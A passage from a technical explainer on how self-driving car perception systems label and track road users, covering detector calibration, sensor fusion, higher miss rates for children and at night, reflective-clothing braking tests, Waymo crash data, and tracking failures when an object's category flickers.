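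Developers can partly make up for this by copying labelled objects from other recordings into each training scene. Lang and colleagues added 15 cars and 8 cyclists to each scene. In their tests of other detector designs, copying objects this way raised average precision by around 3 points. But copying only repeats examples already in the data, so it can't produce a person pushing a bicycle if the recordings contain none.

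Annotation rules add a different kind of error, because they force mixed objects into one category or another. Datasets differ, for example, in how they label a person riding a bicycle. In the nuScenes format, according to the annotation-software company Supervisely, the category is "bicycle" with or without a rider, and the rider is recorded as an attribute. KITTI, an older set of recordings from Karlsruhe, has a "cyclist" category instead. Other schemes label the rider and the bicycle separately.

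When the cyclist gets off and pushes her bicycle, an annotator has to decide whether to draw one box around both or a separate box for each. Either choice is defensible, and the network learns whichever the annotators chose. If they were inconsistent, training teaches the network to split its score between the categories, which is one way to get scores of 0.40 and 0.35.

Burnett, Samavi and colleagues (2019) complain in *aUToTrack* that the leading detectors do well on benchmarks by reproducing the annotators' labels, including their human biases. They meant errors in position, but the complaint seems to apply at least as well to categories. The labels are also incomplete. Lang and colleagues found that their detector sometimes detected real objects the annotators had missed, which a benchmark would ordinarily count as false alarms.

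Road users are harder to classify by lidar when they are farther away. The lidar on the nuScenes cars had 32 beams spread over a vertical angle of 40 degrees. If the beams are evenly spaced, they are about 1.35 metres apart at a distance of 60 metres, so only one or two of them hit a person who is 1.7 metres tall. At its maximum rate, each beam records a point about every 17 centimetres at that distance, or roughly three across a person's body. The network would have to distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist using three to six points. At 20 metres it would have about 30, and lidars with more beams record more points at either distance.

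### When a score of 0.9 doesn't mean 90 percent

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 90 of every 100 boxes scoring 0.9 are correct. Many neural networks are poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration could get worse even as networks made fewer classification errors. A more accurate detector may therefore have less reliable scores.

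To measure the problem, researchers sort detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin, $\bar{s}_b$, with the precision, $\pi_b$:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{s}_b - \pi_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose one bin holds 100 detections with an average score of 0.9, of which 75 are right, and another holds 100 with an average score of 0.5, of which 45 are right. The gaps between average score and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

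Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, applied this measure to two research detectors on nuScenes and found an error of 8.6 points for the camera detector and 15.5 for the lidar detector. The errors rose to 13.0 and 22.5 points on artificially degraded versions of the same scenes, with faults such as snow or excessive brightness. Their plots show that an uncorrected detector is overconfident, scoring its boxes higher than their precision justifies.

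This makes silent failures more likely. In the earlier example, the system called for help when a label scored below 95 percent, and we assumed that 1 in 100 labels scoring 99 percent was wrong. If the lidar detector's average error of 15.5 points applied at that score, about 16 in 100 of those labels would be wrong, and the system would not call for help with any of them. The error at 99 percent may be smaller, since 15.5 points is an average over all scores.

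The simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this changes a network's confidence but not its accuracy. Dividing the raw scores for the woman with the bicycle by 2 gives probabilities of 0.37 for bicycle, 0.34 for pedestrian and 0.29 for other. The detector's confidence falls, but its label is still "bicycle".

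A single correction may not suit every box, because *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that the error varies with the box's properties. It can also change during post-processing. According to *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022), Faster R-CNN's scores for objects are too low before this step and too high after it.

Beemelmanns and colleagues cut the errors to about 3 points for the camera and 2 for the lidar by using a separate correction for each category. On the degraded scenes, the best correction still left errors of about 7 points for each sensor. The researchers' own refinement lowers the confidence for objects that don't resemble the training examples, but on those scenes it reduced the error by only about a quarter of a point more than the best standard correction did. It helped more when they trained the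 camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where it reduced the error from 5.1 points to 3.6.

### When the sensors disagree

One sensor could in principle correct another's mistake, but whether it does depends largely on when the software combines their data. In late fusion, a separate detector processes each sensor's data, and the software then reconciles the results. In early fusion, the software combines the readings, or the features computed from them, before it assigns any category.

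Suppose the camera detector gives the woman with the bicycle the scores from the first example, while the lidar detector gives 0.55 to pedestrian, 0.20 to bicycle and 0.25 to other. A late-fusion system that averages them gets 0.45 for pedestrian, 0.30 for bicycle and 0.25 for other, so it labels her a pedestrian, whereas the camera detector alone would have labeled her a bicycle.

Averaging works only if a given score means the same thing from both detectors. Suppose the camera detector sees a pedestrian and gives 0.70 to pedestrian, 0.20 to bicycle and 0.10 to other, while the lidar detector mistakes her for a pole and gives 0.90 to other and 0.05 to each of the rest. The average is then 0.50 for other and 0.38 for pedestrian, so the system chooses other. If a calibrated lidar detector gave only 0.60 to other and 0.20 to each of the rest, the system would choose pedestrian, with an average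 of 0.45 against 0.35. The more overconfident detector therefore has too much influence on the result. In tests by Beemelmanns and colleagues, the lidar detector was less well calibrated than the camera detector.

Other late-fusion systems use only one sensor to assign the category. Burnett and colleagues describe one such system on the University of Toronto's student-built car. The camera detector draws the boxes and assigns the categories. The software then looks for lidar points inside each box, groups them and uses the most plausible group to calculate the object's position. The lidar therefore can't change a correct label, but if the camera detector misses a pedestrian, the software never uses the lidar points reflected from that person.

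That is a serious limitation, because the team's fast camera detector had a recall of only 65 percent on KITTI. A more thorough detector reached 94 percent but needed more than 1.5 seconds per image, during which a car at 45 mph travels 30 metres. The team used the fast one on the road. It processes many images per second, so it may still detect a pedestrian it missed in one of them.

Early fusion avoids having to reconcile finished labels. The network might learn that a thin upright shape in the lidar data is a person if the camera features at the same spot suggest legs. But the readings have to refer to the same spot. If the lidar and the camera are misaligned by one degree, the points from a pedestrian 60 metres away land about a metre to one side in the image, probably on empty road. The network would then combine a person's shape with the appearance of asphalt. *CoreNet* (2025) presents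 a network designed to handle such mismatches. *FlowCalib* (2026) tested misaligned sensors and found that the lidar's alignment with the vehicle mattered most for detection.

With early fusion, the network may also output a single confident label where two separate detectors would have disagreed, and that disagreement could have served as a warning. More sensors do not guarantee a better result. In 2018, Lang and colleagues built a lidar-only detector that was better than the published combinations of camera and lidar at detecting cars and cyclists, though not pedestrians.

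### Do newer systems still use labels?

Many recent detectors combine camera and lidar features on a shared bird's-eye view of the road. Lidar features are easy to place on this view. To place camera features, the network has to estimate how far away each part of the image is, and a wrong estimate puts them in the wrong place. Some detectors also do without anchors. Those that Beemelmanns and colleagues tested start from 900 learned "queries", each of which can represent one object. These changes affect how the network finds and locates objects, but it still gives every box a score for each category on a fixed list.

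Open-vocabulary detectors can look for categories outside a fixed list. They learn from images paired with text, so a developer can add a category by describing it, such as "person pushing a bicycle", without first collecting thousands of labelled examples. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* applies this approach to 3D detection, using a model that outlines the objects specified by a prompt.

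The detector still assigns an explicit label, but the label is now a phrase that someone had to think of. Two phrases can also nearly tie, as "bicycle" and "pedestrian" did. The usual benchmark, nuScenes, is not much help in judging the benefit, because none of its ten categories is for a person pushing a bicycle.

A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, can describe the whole scene. "A woman is pushing a bicycle across the road" describes Herzberg better than any label Uber's software gave her. But a planner needs positions and speeds within fractions of a second, and the model's description can be wrong even when it is fluent.

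End-to-end driving networks, such as Tesla's, learn largely from examples of driving and may need no label. This helps with mixed objects, because evidence for "pedestrian" and evidence for "bicycle" can both influence the braking, and the network doesn't have to discard the weaker evidence. Rare road users are still rare in the training data, however, so the network may respond badly to them.

Developers can also train an end-to-end network to output labelled boxes, for example to show on the driver's screen. But the driving commands may not depend on those boxes, so a correct "pedestrian" label on the screen is weak evidence that the car will brake for the pedestrian. When they don't, precision and recall for each category are much less useful for predicting how the car will drive. Testers have to stage the situation, on a track or in simulation, and measure whether the car slows down in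 time.

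## Which road users are missed or mislabelled

Published error rates come from research detectors run on stored images, from production cars driven at dummies on a test track, and from the crash records of robotaxis. A rate from one setting doesn't apply to another. A research detector usually gets a single camera image, whereas a robotaxi has lidar, radar and many successive images of the same person. A production car may detect someone and still not brake, because its makers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms.

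Benchmark scores by category omit most of the comparisons relevant to this section. The standard nuScenes task merges children and adults into one "pedestrian" category and doesn't score wheelchairs or pushchairs. Researchers who want to compare groups of people have to add their own labels.

### Detectors miss children more often

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight camera-only research detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets recorded in Europe and the United States. Two annotators marked pedestrians as child or adult and as male or female. The researchers kept only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, so hardly any of the misses can be explained by a parked car or another person hiding the pedestrian.

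A pedestrian counted as detected if the software drew a "person" box that overlapped the true box by more than half. A pedestrian whom the software boxed but labelled as something else therefore counted as missed, so these rates combine misses with mislabelling.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
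| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

On average, the detectors missed 43.9 percent of children and 23.8 percent of adults. The relative gap was widest in the best detectors. Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer people of any age than PRNet did, but it was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult.

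The images contained only 591 labelled children, against 19,524 adults, so the exact miss rates for children are rough, but there is little doubt that they are higher than for adults. Li and colleagues compared the two groups for each detector on each dataset, and in 30 of the 32 comparisons the detector missed a significantly higher share of children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that an older generation of methods detected children less well.

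Li and colleagues suspect that the detectors miss children more often because children are smaller. Children fill smaller boxes in the image, and so do the pedestrians that the detectors miss. This explanation is plausible, but a better test would compare children with adults who look equally tall because they are farther away. Children were also only 3 percent of the labelled pedestrians, and if they are as rare in the training images, the networks have had few examples to learn from.

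Even if detectors miss children more often than adults only because children are smaller, children are still worse off. A child 1.2 metres tall at 40 metres looks as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 60 metres. If the detector responds only to people above a certain height in pixels, the car has 20 metres less in which to stop for the child, or one second less at 45 mph.

### The studies of skin tone disagree

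The same researchers compared 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians in the American images. On average, the eight detectors missed 30.2 percent of the light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7 percent of the dark-skinned ones. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed a significantly larger share of light-skinned people. RetinaNet had the largest gap of the three, missing 8.3 percent of light-skinned people and 4.4 percent of dark-skinned people. The four detectors designed for pedestrians showed no significant difference between the groups.

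Other papers report the opposite. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which studies detection in bad weather, cites an earlier test in which Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN detected light-skinned people more reliably. It also cites a paper by Li and colleagues as finding that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often. That paper is presumably an earlier version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, since the figures above don't support that finding. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) still cites the higher miss rate for darker skin as an established result.

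Faster R-CNN gave opposite results in different studies. In the test by Li and colleagues, it missed 5.9 percent of light-skinned pedestrians and 3.3 percent of dark-skinned ones, the reverse of the earlier finding. The basic design is the same, so the difference probably comes from the training or the test images. Skin also covers very few pixels on a clothed person 50 pixels tall. These results don't rule out an effect of skin tone, but a gap of a few points that changes direction between studies is much weaker evidence than the age gap, which appears in every detector.

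The results from the night images are inconclusive. The detectors again missed slightly more of the light-skinned group, but the average difference was not significant, and the percentages imply that these images included only 119 dark-skinned people.

The result for sex is a little firmer. By day the detectors missed 17.2 percent of men and 17.3 percent of women. At night they missed 33.2 percent of men and 36.6 percent of women, and six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women than men. The reason for the gap at night is unclear. Clothing is an obvious candidate, but the annotators did not label it.

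### Darkness, rain and glare

Darkness raised miss rates more than sex or skin tone did in these tests. The average miss rate for adults doubled from 18.8 percent by day to 37.7 percent at night. Detectors varied widely, with Faster R-CNN's miss rate rising from 4.5 to 7.3 percent and CSP's from 28.6 to 63.4 percent. The average for children at night was 63.2 percent, based on only 71 children, a count calculated from the percentages.

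Rain is harder to study with recorded images, because people mostly record in decent weather. Li and colleagues had too few images of fog or snow to test either. They labelled 277 images as rainy and 3,800 as not rainy, and could not classify another 1,856. They did not label low sun or oncoming headlamps separately, so their results do not separate glare from overall brightness and contrast. Beemelmanns and colleagues used artificially snowy and overexposed scenes, but the calibration error they measured on those scenes concerns the detector's confidence, not the share of pedestrians it missed.

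Production cars also do worse in the dark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, found that automatic emergency braking cuts pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall. The effect was negligible on dark roads, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness.

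### Reflective clothing

Pedestrians are told to wear something reflective at night. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested whether reflective clothing also helps emergency braking in three production cars, the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. Each car approached a crosswalk at 25 mph while an adult dummy crossed from the left or the right. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black trousers with a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips were placed there because people recognise a person very quickly from the way the joints move.

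The researchers also tested the cars with no lighting at the crosswalk, with 10 lux, and with 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends. The table gives the average reduction in speed before impact for two of the cars with their headlamps dipped.

| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
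| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Subaru stopped in every trial except one, in which the dummy wore the strips in 10 lux of light, and it still slowed by more than 80 percent in that trial. The Honda hit the dummy in 84 percent of its trials and the Mazda in 88 percent. Neither car slowed for a dummy wearing the strips under any lighting. At 20 lux, the Honda slowed by 39 percent for a dummy in plain black but did not slow when the dummy wore a reflective jacket.

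The study was small, with 167 trials in total and at most three per condition for each crossing direction, and Kidd and Spivey ran no significance tests. Some of the finer differences may be noise, such as the Honda doing better for white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. The zeros for the strips are less likely to be noise, because they recur at every light level in two cars from different makers.

The tests don't show whether the software failed to detect the dummy, labelled it as something else, or detected it with too little confidence to brake. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips broke the dummy's outline into segments that the software no longer recognised as a person. Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that didn't brake for the dummy wearing the strips had radar, which black cloth and bright tape shouldn't have affected much.

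IIHS had given the same model of Honda its second-highest rating, "advanced", for pedestrian braking at night. The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey worry that standard dummies encourage carmakers to design for the dummy, a familiar problem with fixed tests. The result may not apply to road workers, because their reflective strips are usually on bright orange or yellow cloth, which the study did not include. But it is a good reason to test that clothing soon.

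### Scooters, wheelchairs and pushchairs

E-scooter riders are the most obvious candidates for mislabelling, because they stand upright like pedestrians but can move several times as fast. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company's account of its robotaxi tests, identifies scooter and skateboard riders as a challenge for this reason. Riders travelling faster than 5 metres per second came within 3 metres of the car 17 times as often in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in the suburb of Chandler, where Waymo had collected its core test scenarios. Those scenarios did not adequately cover riders who suddenly swerved out of a crosswalk or rode against the traffic.

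A wrong label can make the software assume the wrong speed. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in two seconds, while a scooter rider at 5 metres per second covers 10. Software that treats the rider as a typical pedestrian will predict her position wrongly by about 7 metres, or roughly four car widths, unless it uses her measured speed instead of the assumed walking speed.

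Research detectors have similar trouble. According to *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (2022), a detector may miss a partly hidden e-scooter rider or label the rider a pedestrian. Lang and colleagues' lidar detector commonly confused pedestrians with cyclists, even with no scooters involved.

Useful miss rates are scarce for wheelchair users and people with pushchairs. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) introduces a test set of 467 photographs and points out that wheelchairs don't all look alike. But its purpose is to identify the type of wheelchair so that an automated vehicle can accommodate it, not to detect wheelchair users in the road.

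Much of the difficulty comes from small samples. If a test set contains 30 wheelchair users and a detector misses three, the measured miss rate is 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 27 percent. Such a test could fail to show that a detector misses wheelchair users several times as often as other pedestrians.

### A hidden child in Santa Monica

Occlusion, where something such as a parked car blocks the sensors' view, is a different problem from mislabelling. Training on more images of children won't help a camera detect a child it can't see. The remedy is for the car to slow down where someone might emerge.

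On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, moved to its front and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlamp. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

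In a statement quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Waymo says its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the 17 mph and the braking, but gives no impact speed or comparison with a human.

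The comparison is plausible. If the computer and the human both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the limit in Uber's test car, the computer would have to start braking about 0.3 seconds sooner to hit her at 6 mph rather than 14, which it could well manage. But in the model the human drives at the same speed as the computer, and a careful driver might have been going slower past a school at drop-off time.

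On Waymo's figures, the car would probably have stopped just short of her if it had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17. It slowed from 17 to 6 mph before hitting her. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at $\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 15.9$ mph. The speed limit at the collision site was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone ended about 12 metres before it.

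The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, is examining a similar question. It opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January into whether the car showed enough caution near the school, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. The evaluation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. When the NTSB published its preliminary facts on 3 March, its investigation and NHTSA's were both open, and the board had not determined a probable cause.

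### What robotaxi crash rates show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares its injury crashes with the number it would expect from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Injury crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
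| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Chance alone can't explain the gap between seven and the expected 93, even though seven is a small number. A 95 percent Poisson interval around seven runs from about 3 to 14, and even the upper end is about 84 percent below 93.

Waymo raises the expected number of pedestrian crashes because it assumes that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes aren't reported to the police. If that adjustment applies evenly across crash types, removing it would lower the expected number to about 63, and Waymo's seven crashes would still be 89 percent fewer. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo can't adjust it for time of day.

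In *Rise of the machines*, an independent comparison, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. The estimate is based on 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), and uses mileage figures from Waymo.

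The two analyses agree closely on injury crashes of all kinds, with reductions of 81 percent in the IIHS study and 82 percent in Waymo's. Their San Francisco figures differ more. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that the IIHS study found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes there, and suggests that inconsistent judgements about what is reportable may be the reason. Waymo claims 90 percent fewer injury crashes in the city. Both figures could be right, because they measure different outcomes over different periods.

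Some critics' complaint that outsiders lack the raw data to check any of this is fairer for other companies than for Waymo. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* says that anyone can download Waymo's crash data, and that reviewers at the publication Understanding AI regularly check how Waymo classifies its crashes and have occasionally found errors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates cover only operators that publish their mileage.

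Low crash rates are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians and cyclists, but they are a poor measure of how often the cars fail to recognise them. A car can miss a pedestrian in several images and detect her in the next, or mislabel her and still drive around her, and no crash is recorded in either case. Driving slowly also prevents injuries, whether or not the perception system works well. Calculating a miss rate would require the number of pedestrians the cars encountered, which the crash data do not include.

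Even serious mistakes can fail to appear in injury figures. Blad reports that the Austin school district documented 23 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. According to Waymo, none involved a collision. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how another Waymo car pulled away and killed a cat that had been under it for several seconds. In either case, the cause might have been a perception error or a poor decision by the planner.

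The figures also include crashes that better perception could not have prevented. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo vehicle, according to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of fault, so its crash count should include this one.

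The Santa Monica collision is presumably one of the seven pedestrian crashes, and if Waymo's account is right, the car detected the girl immediately. Seven crashes are far too few to compare children with adults, or people in reflective jackets with people in black. Waymo could make those comparisons from its own recordings by measuring how late its software detected each pedestrian its cars passed, most of whom they never came close to hitting.

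## Following an object whose category changes

A detector processes each sensor reading separately, so it may label a woman pushing a bicycle "pedestrian" and, a tenth of a second later, "bicycle". The tracker then has to determine whether the two detections belong to one object. If it doesn't link them, it records her as a new object with no recorded path and no known speed.

### The tracking loop

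Some newer designs detect and track objects in a single network. But *CLIFT* (2026), a paper on tracking pedestrians by lidar, notes that the default in 3D is still to run a detector first and link its output over time afterwards. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019) describes a simple tracker of this kind, which repeats five steps for every lidar scan:

1. The detector produces boxes from the new scan.
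2. A Kalman filter predicts where each tracked object should be by now.
3. The tracker matches the new boxes to the predicted positions.
4. The filter corrects each matched track, using its new box.
5. The tracker starts new tracks for unmatched boxes and deletes tracks whose objects have disappeared.

The Kalman filter is a standard method for estimating how something moves from noisy measurements. For each object it stores a state $x$, such as position and speed, and a matrix $P$ that describes how uncertain the state is. Burnett and colleagues assume that every object keeps its speed from one reading to the next. The prediction is then

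$$x' = Ax, \qquad P' = APA^T + Q$$

The matrix $A$ adds speed times elapsed time to the position, and $Q$ adds some uncertainty, because people do change speed. When the detector reports a new position $y$, the filter corrects the prediction:

$$K = P'C^T(CP'C^T + R)^{-1}$$

$$x = x' + K(y - Cx'), \qquad P = (I - KC)P'$$

Here $C$ picks out the part of the state that the detector measures, which is position but not speed. $R$ describes the measurement noise, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the gain $K$ sets how far the estimate moves from the prediction towards the detection.

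Suppose a pedestrian is 3.00 metres from the kerb and walking away from it at 1.4 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the filter predicts that she is at 3.14 metres, but the detector measures her at 3.24 metres. If the two figures are equally uncertain, the gain for position is one half and the new estimate is 3.19 metres. The filter also raises its estimate of her speed a little, because her measured position is further from the kerb than it predicted.

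Step 3 requires a measure of how well a box fits a track. Burnett and colleagues give each track the nearest detection within a fixed radius. Chiu, Prioletti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving*, measure the distance relative to the filter's uncertainty, which is called the Mahalanobis distance. A half-metre gap is then large for a track with an uncertainty of 0.1 metres but unremarkable for one with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres.

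Other trackers match boxes by overlap. In the simplest version, each possible pair gets a mismatch score of 1 minus the overlap between the predicted box and the detected one. *CORT* (Cittadini, De Siena and Buttazzo, 2024) refines this score, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the set of pairs with the lowest total. This helps in a crowd, where giving one track its nearest box can leave the neighbouring track with none.

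Trackers usually treat a new track as provisional, in case the detection was a false alarm. In an example from Cittadini and colleagues, the tracker must match a track in five consecutive readings before accepting it. Burnett and colleagues delete a provisional track after one missed reading, and an established track after five misses in a row. At ten readings per second, a five-reading trial takes half a second, during which a car at 45 mph travels 10 metres.

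### Where the category comes in

Many trackers use an object's category because it improves their predictions, although nothing in this loop requires one. Burnett and colleagues search for a pedestrian's next position within 0.6 metres and for a vehicle's within 2 metres, since a vehicle can go further in a tenth of a second. *A two-stage data association approach for 3D Multi-object Tracking* (2021) predicts that cars, buses and trucks will keep turning at their current rate and that pedestrians will go straight. In *DINO-CoDT* (2025), the category determines which matching algorithm the tracker runs.

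The riskiest way to use the category is to match boxes only to tracks with the same label, because this breaks the link to an object's earlier track whenever the detector changes the object's label. Cittadini and colleagues restrict matching this way to save time. They match with the Hungarian algorithm, whose work grows with the cube of the number of objects, so six objects take about 216 steps together but only 24 if they fall into three categories of two. The restriction also prevents the tracker from confusing a pedestrian with a passing car.

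Cittadini and colleagues describe a case where the detector correctly labels a car, then labels it a bus two readings later. The "car" track now has no matching box, so the tracker moves it using only the filter's predictions. The "bus" box has no matching track, so the tracker starts a new, tentative one. As a result, the tracker briefly lists the car as two objects.

If the correct label returns within a reading or two, little harm results, because the old track is still roughly in the right place and picks up the car again, and the tracker drops the new one. If the wrong label lasts longer than the tracker keeps an unmatched track, the tracker deletes the old track and follows the car as a "bus" with no earlier history. The problem might be worse for an object whose label has flickered since it first appeared, because no track completes its trial if the label never holds for five readings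 in a row.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a related fault in Uber's test car in Tempe. After an object's label changed, the car ignored that object's tracking history when generating new paths.

Cittadini and colleagues suggest raising the detector's confidence threshold so that unreliable labels never reach the tracker. They accept that this causes more missed detections, but argue that the Kalman filter can bridge them. The filter can do this only for an object that already has an established track. A higher threshold delays the start of a track for a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van, and no filter can make up for that delay.

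### What a lost history costs

Position readings always contain some error, and even a small one can cause a large error in estimated speed. Suppose each reading is off by about 0.1 metres, independently of the others, and readings come every 0.1 seconds. The difference between two consecutive positions then has an error of about $\sqrt{2} \times 0.1 \approx 0.14$ metres. Dividing by 0.1 seconds gives a speed error of about 1.4 metres per second, which is walking pace.

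More readings help a great deal. If the tracker fits a straight line to $n$ readings of a person moving at constant speed, the error in speed is

$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sigma}{\Delta t}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the error of one reading and $\Delta t$ is the time between readings.

| Readings | Time covered | Error in speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 s | 1.41 m/s |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 0.71 m/s |
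| 6 | 0.5 s | 0.24 m/s |
| 11 | 1.0 s | 0.10 m/s |

With only two readings, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second would seem to be standing still or moving backwards about one time in six. After a full second of readings, this would almost never happen. A tracker that discards the history goes back to two readings, as in the first row of the table, or to a single reading, which gives no speed at all.

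Some trackers assign a default speed to each new track. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (Schäfer, Alrifaee and Hashemi, 2025) describes a pole-mounted lidar that tracks the people and vehicles below it. The software gives every new track a speed of zero, so it initially treats a person who gets a new track while walking as stationary.

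A change of label could distort the estimated speed even if the tracker keeps the object's history. Trackers commonly treat the centre of the box as the object's position, so an error in the box's size can shift the position too. Schäfer and colleagues measured a typical position error of 0.52 metres for a test car, and traced much of it to boxes that were too short or too wide. If a detector fitted a longer box after relabelling a pedestrian as a bicycle, and the centre moved by 0.3 metres between two readings a tenth of a second apart, the raw positions would imply an extra 3 metres per second. The Kalman filter would smooth out only part of that jump.

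The loss is smaller if the detector estimates speed itself, because it can then give a new track a speed immediately. It usually estimates speed from several scans at once, so it has a short history of its own, which a new label needn't erase. *SimpleTrack* (2021) compares a Kalman filter with a method that uses the detector's speed estimates, and the two perform almost equally well. Radar helps less with someone crossing the road at a right angle, because it measures speed towards or away from the car, and that person has almost none.

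### Matching without categories

The obvious remedy is to ignore the label when matching. In *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2024) let any box continue any track, then gave the whole track its most frequent label. They compared this with matching only within each category on BDD100K, a set of driving videos. The table shows how often the tracker switched an object's identity, meaning that it continued the same object under a different number.

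| Road user | Matching within a category | Matching without categories |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | 52 | 29 |
| Motorcycles | 11 | 8 |
| Buses | 70 | 45 |
| Trucks | 219 | 192 |
| Bicycles | 144 | 143 |
| Pedestrians | 2,236 | 2,209 |
| Cars | 6,018 | 5,917 |

The method helped most with riders and buses, which suggests the detector often confused them with something else. It made almost no difference to pedestrians or bicycles, presumably because most of their identity switches have other causes, such as people walking in front of one another. The counts for riders and motorcycles are small, and two of the three accuracy scores for trucks got slightly worse.

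Ignoring the label also makes it easier to confuse one object with another. *Multiple Object Detection and Tracking in Panoramic Videos for Cycling Safety Analysis* (2024) reports that a tracker without categories made wrong matches when objects of different kinds passed close to each other. Such a tracker could assign a cyclist's track and speed to a pedestrian the cyclist had just passed. As a compromise, the paper allows matches between similar categories, such as cars and trucks or bicycles and motorcycles. Those pairs would not have helped in Tempe, where the labels switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". A tracker for city streets would also need to allow matches between "pedestrian" and "bicycle", although separate road users in these two categories are the most likely to be close together.

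Another approach is to repair broken tracks afterwards by joining fragments whose movements fit together. *Detection Is Not the Finish Line* (2026) applies this to people and robots filmed by several cameras. In one scene, the detector's output contained 74 identities for one type of robot, although at most seven of those robots were present at any time. Joining fragments cut the number of identities to 17. But a tracker can join two fragments only once the second one exists, and a car may need the object's speed before then. In the same paper, giving each object its most frequent label, as Qin and colleagues did, made no difference to the score.

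### Adding up the labels

A majority vote gives a hesitant label as much weight as a confident one. A tracker can instead multiply the probabilities. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) does this for animals on video, using a rule that works equally well for road users:

$$p_c = \frac{p_c^{\text{old}}\,p_c^{\text{new}}}{\sum_m p_m^{\text{old}}\,p_m^{\text{new}}}$$

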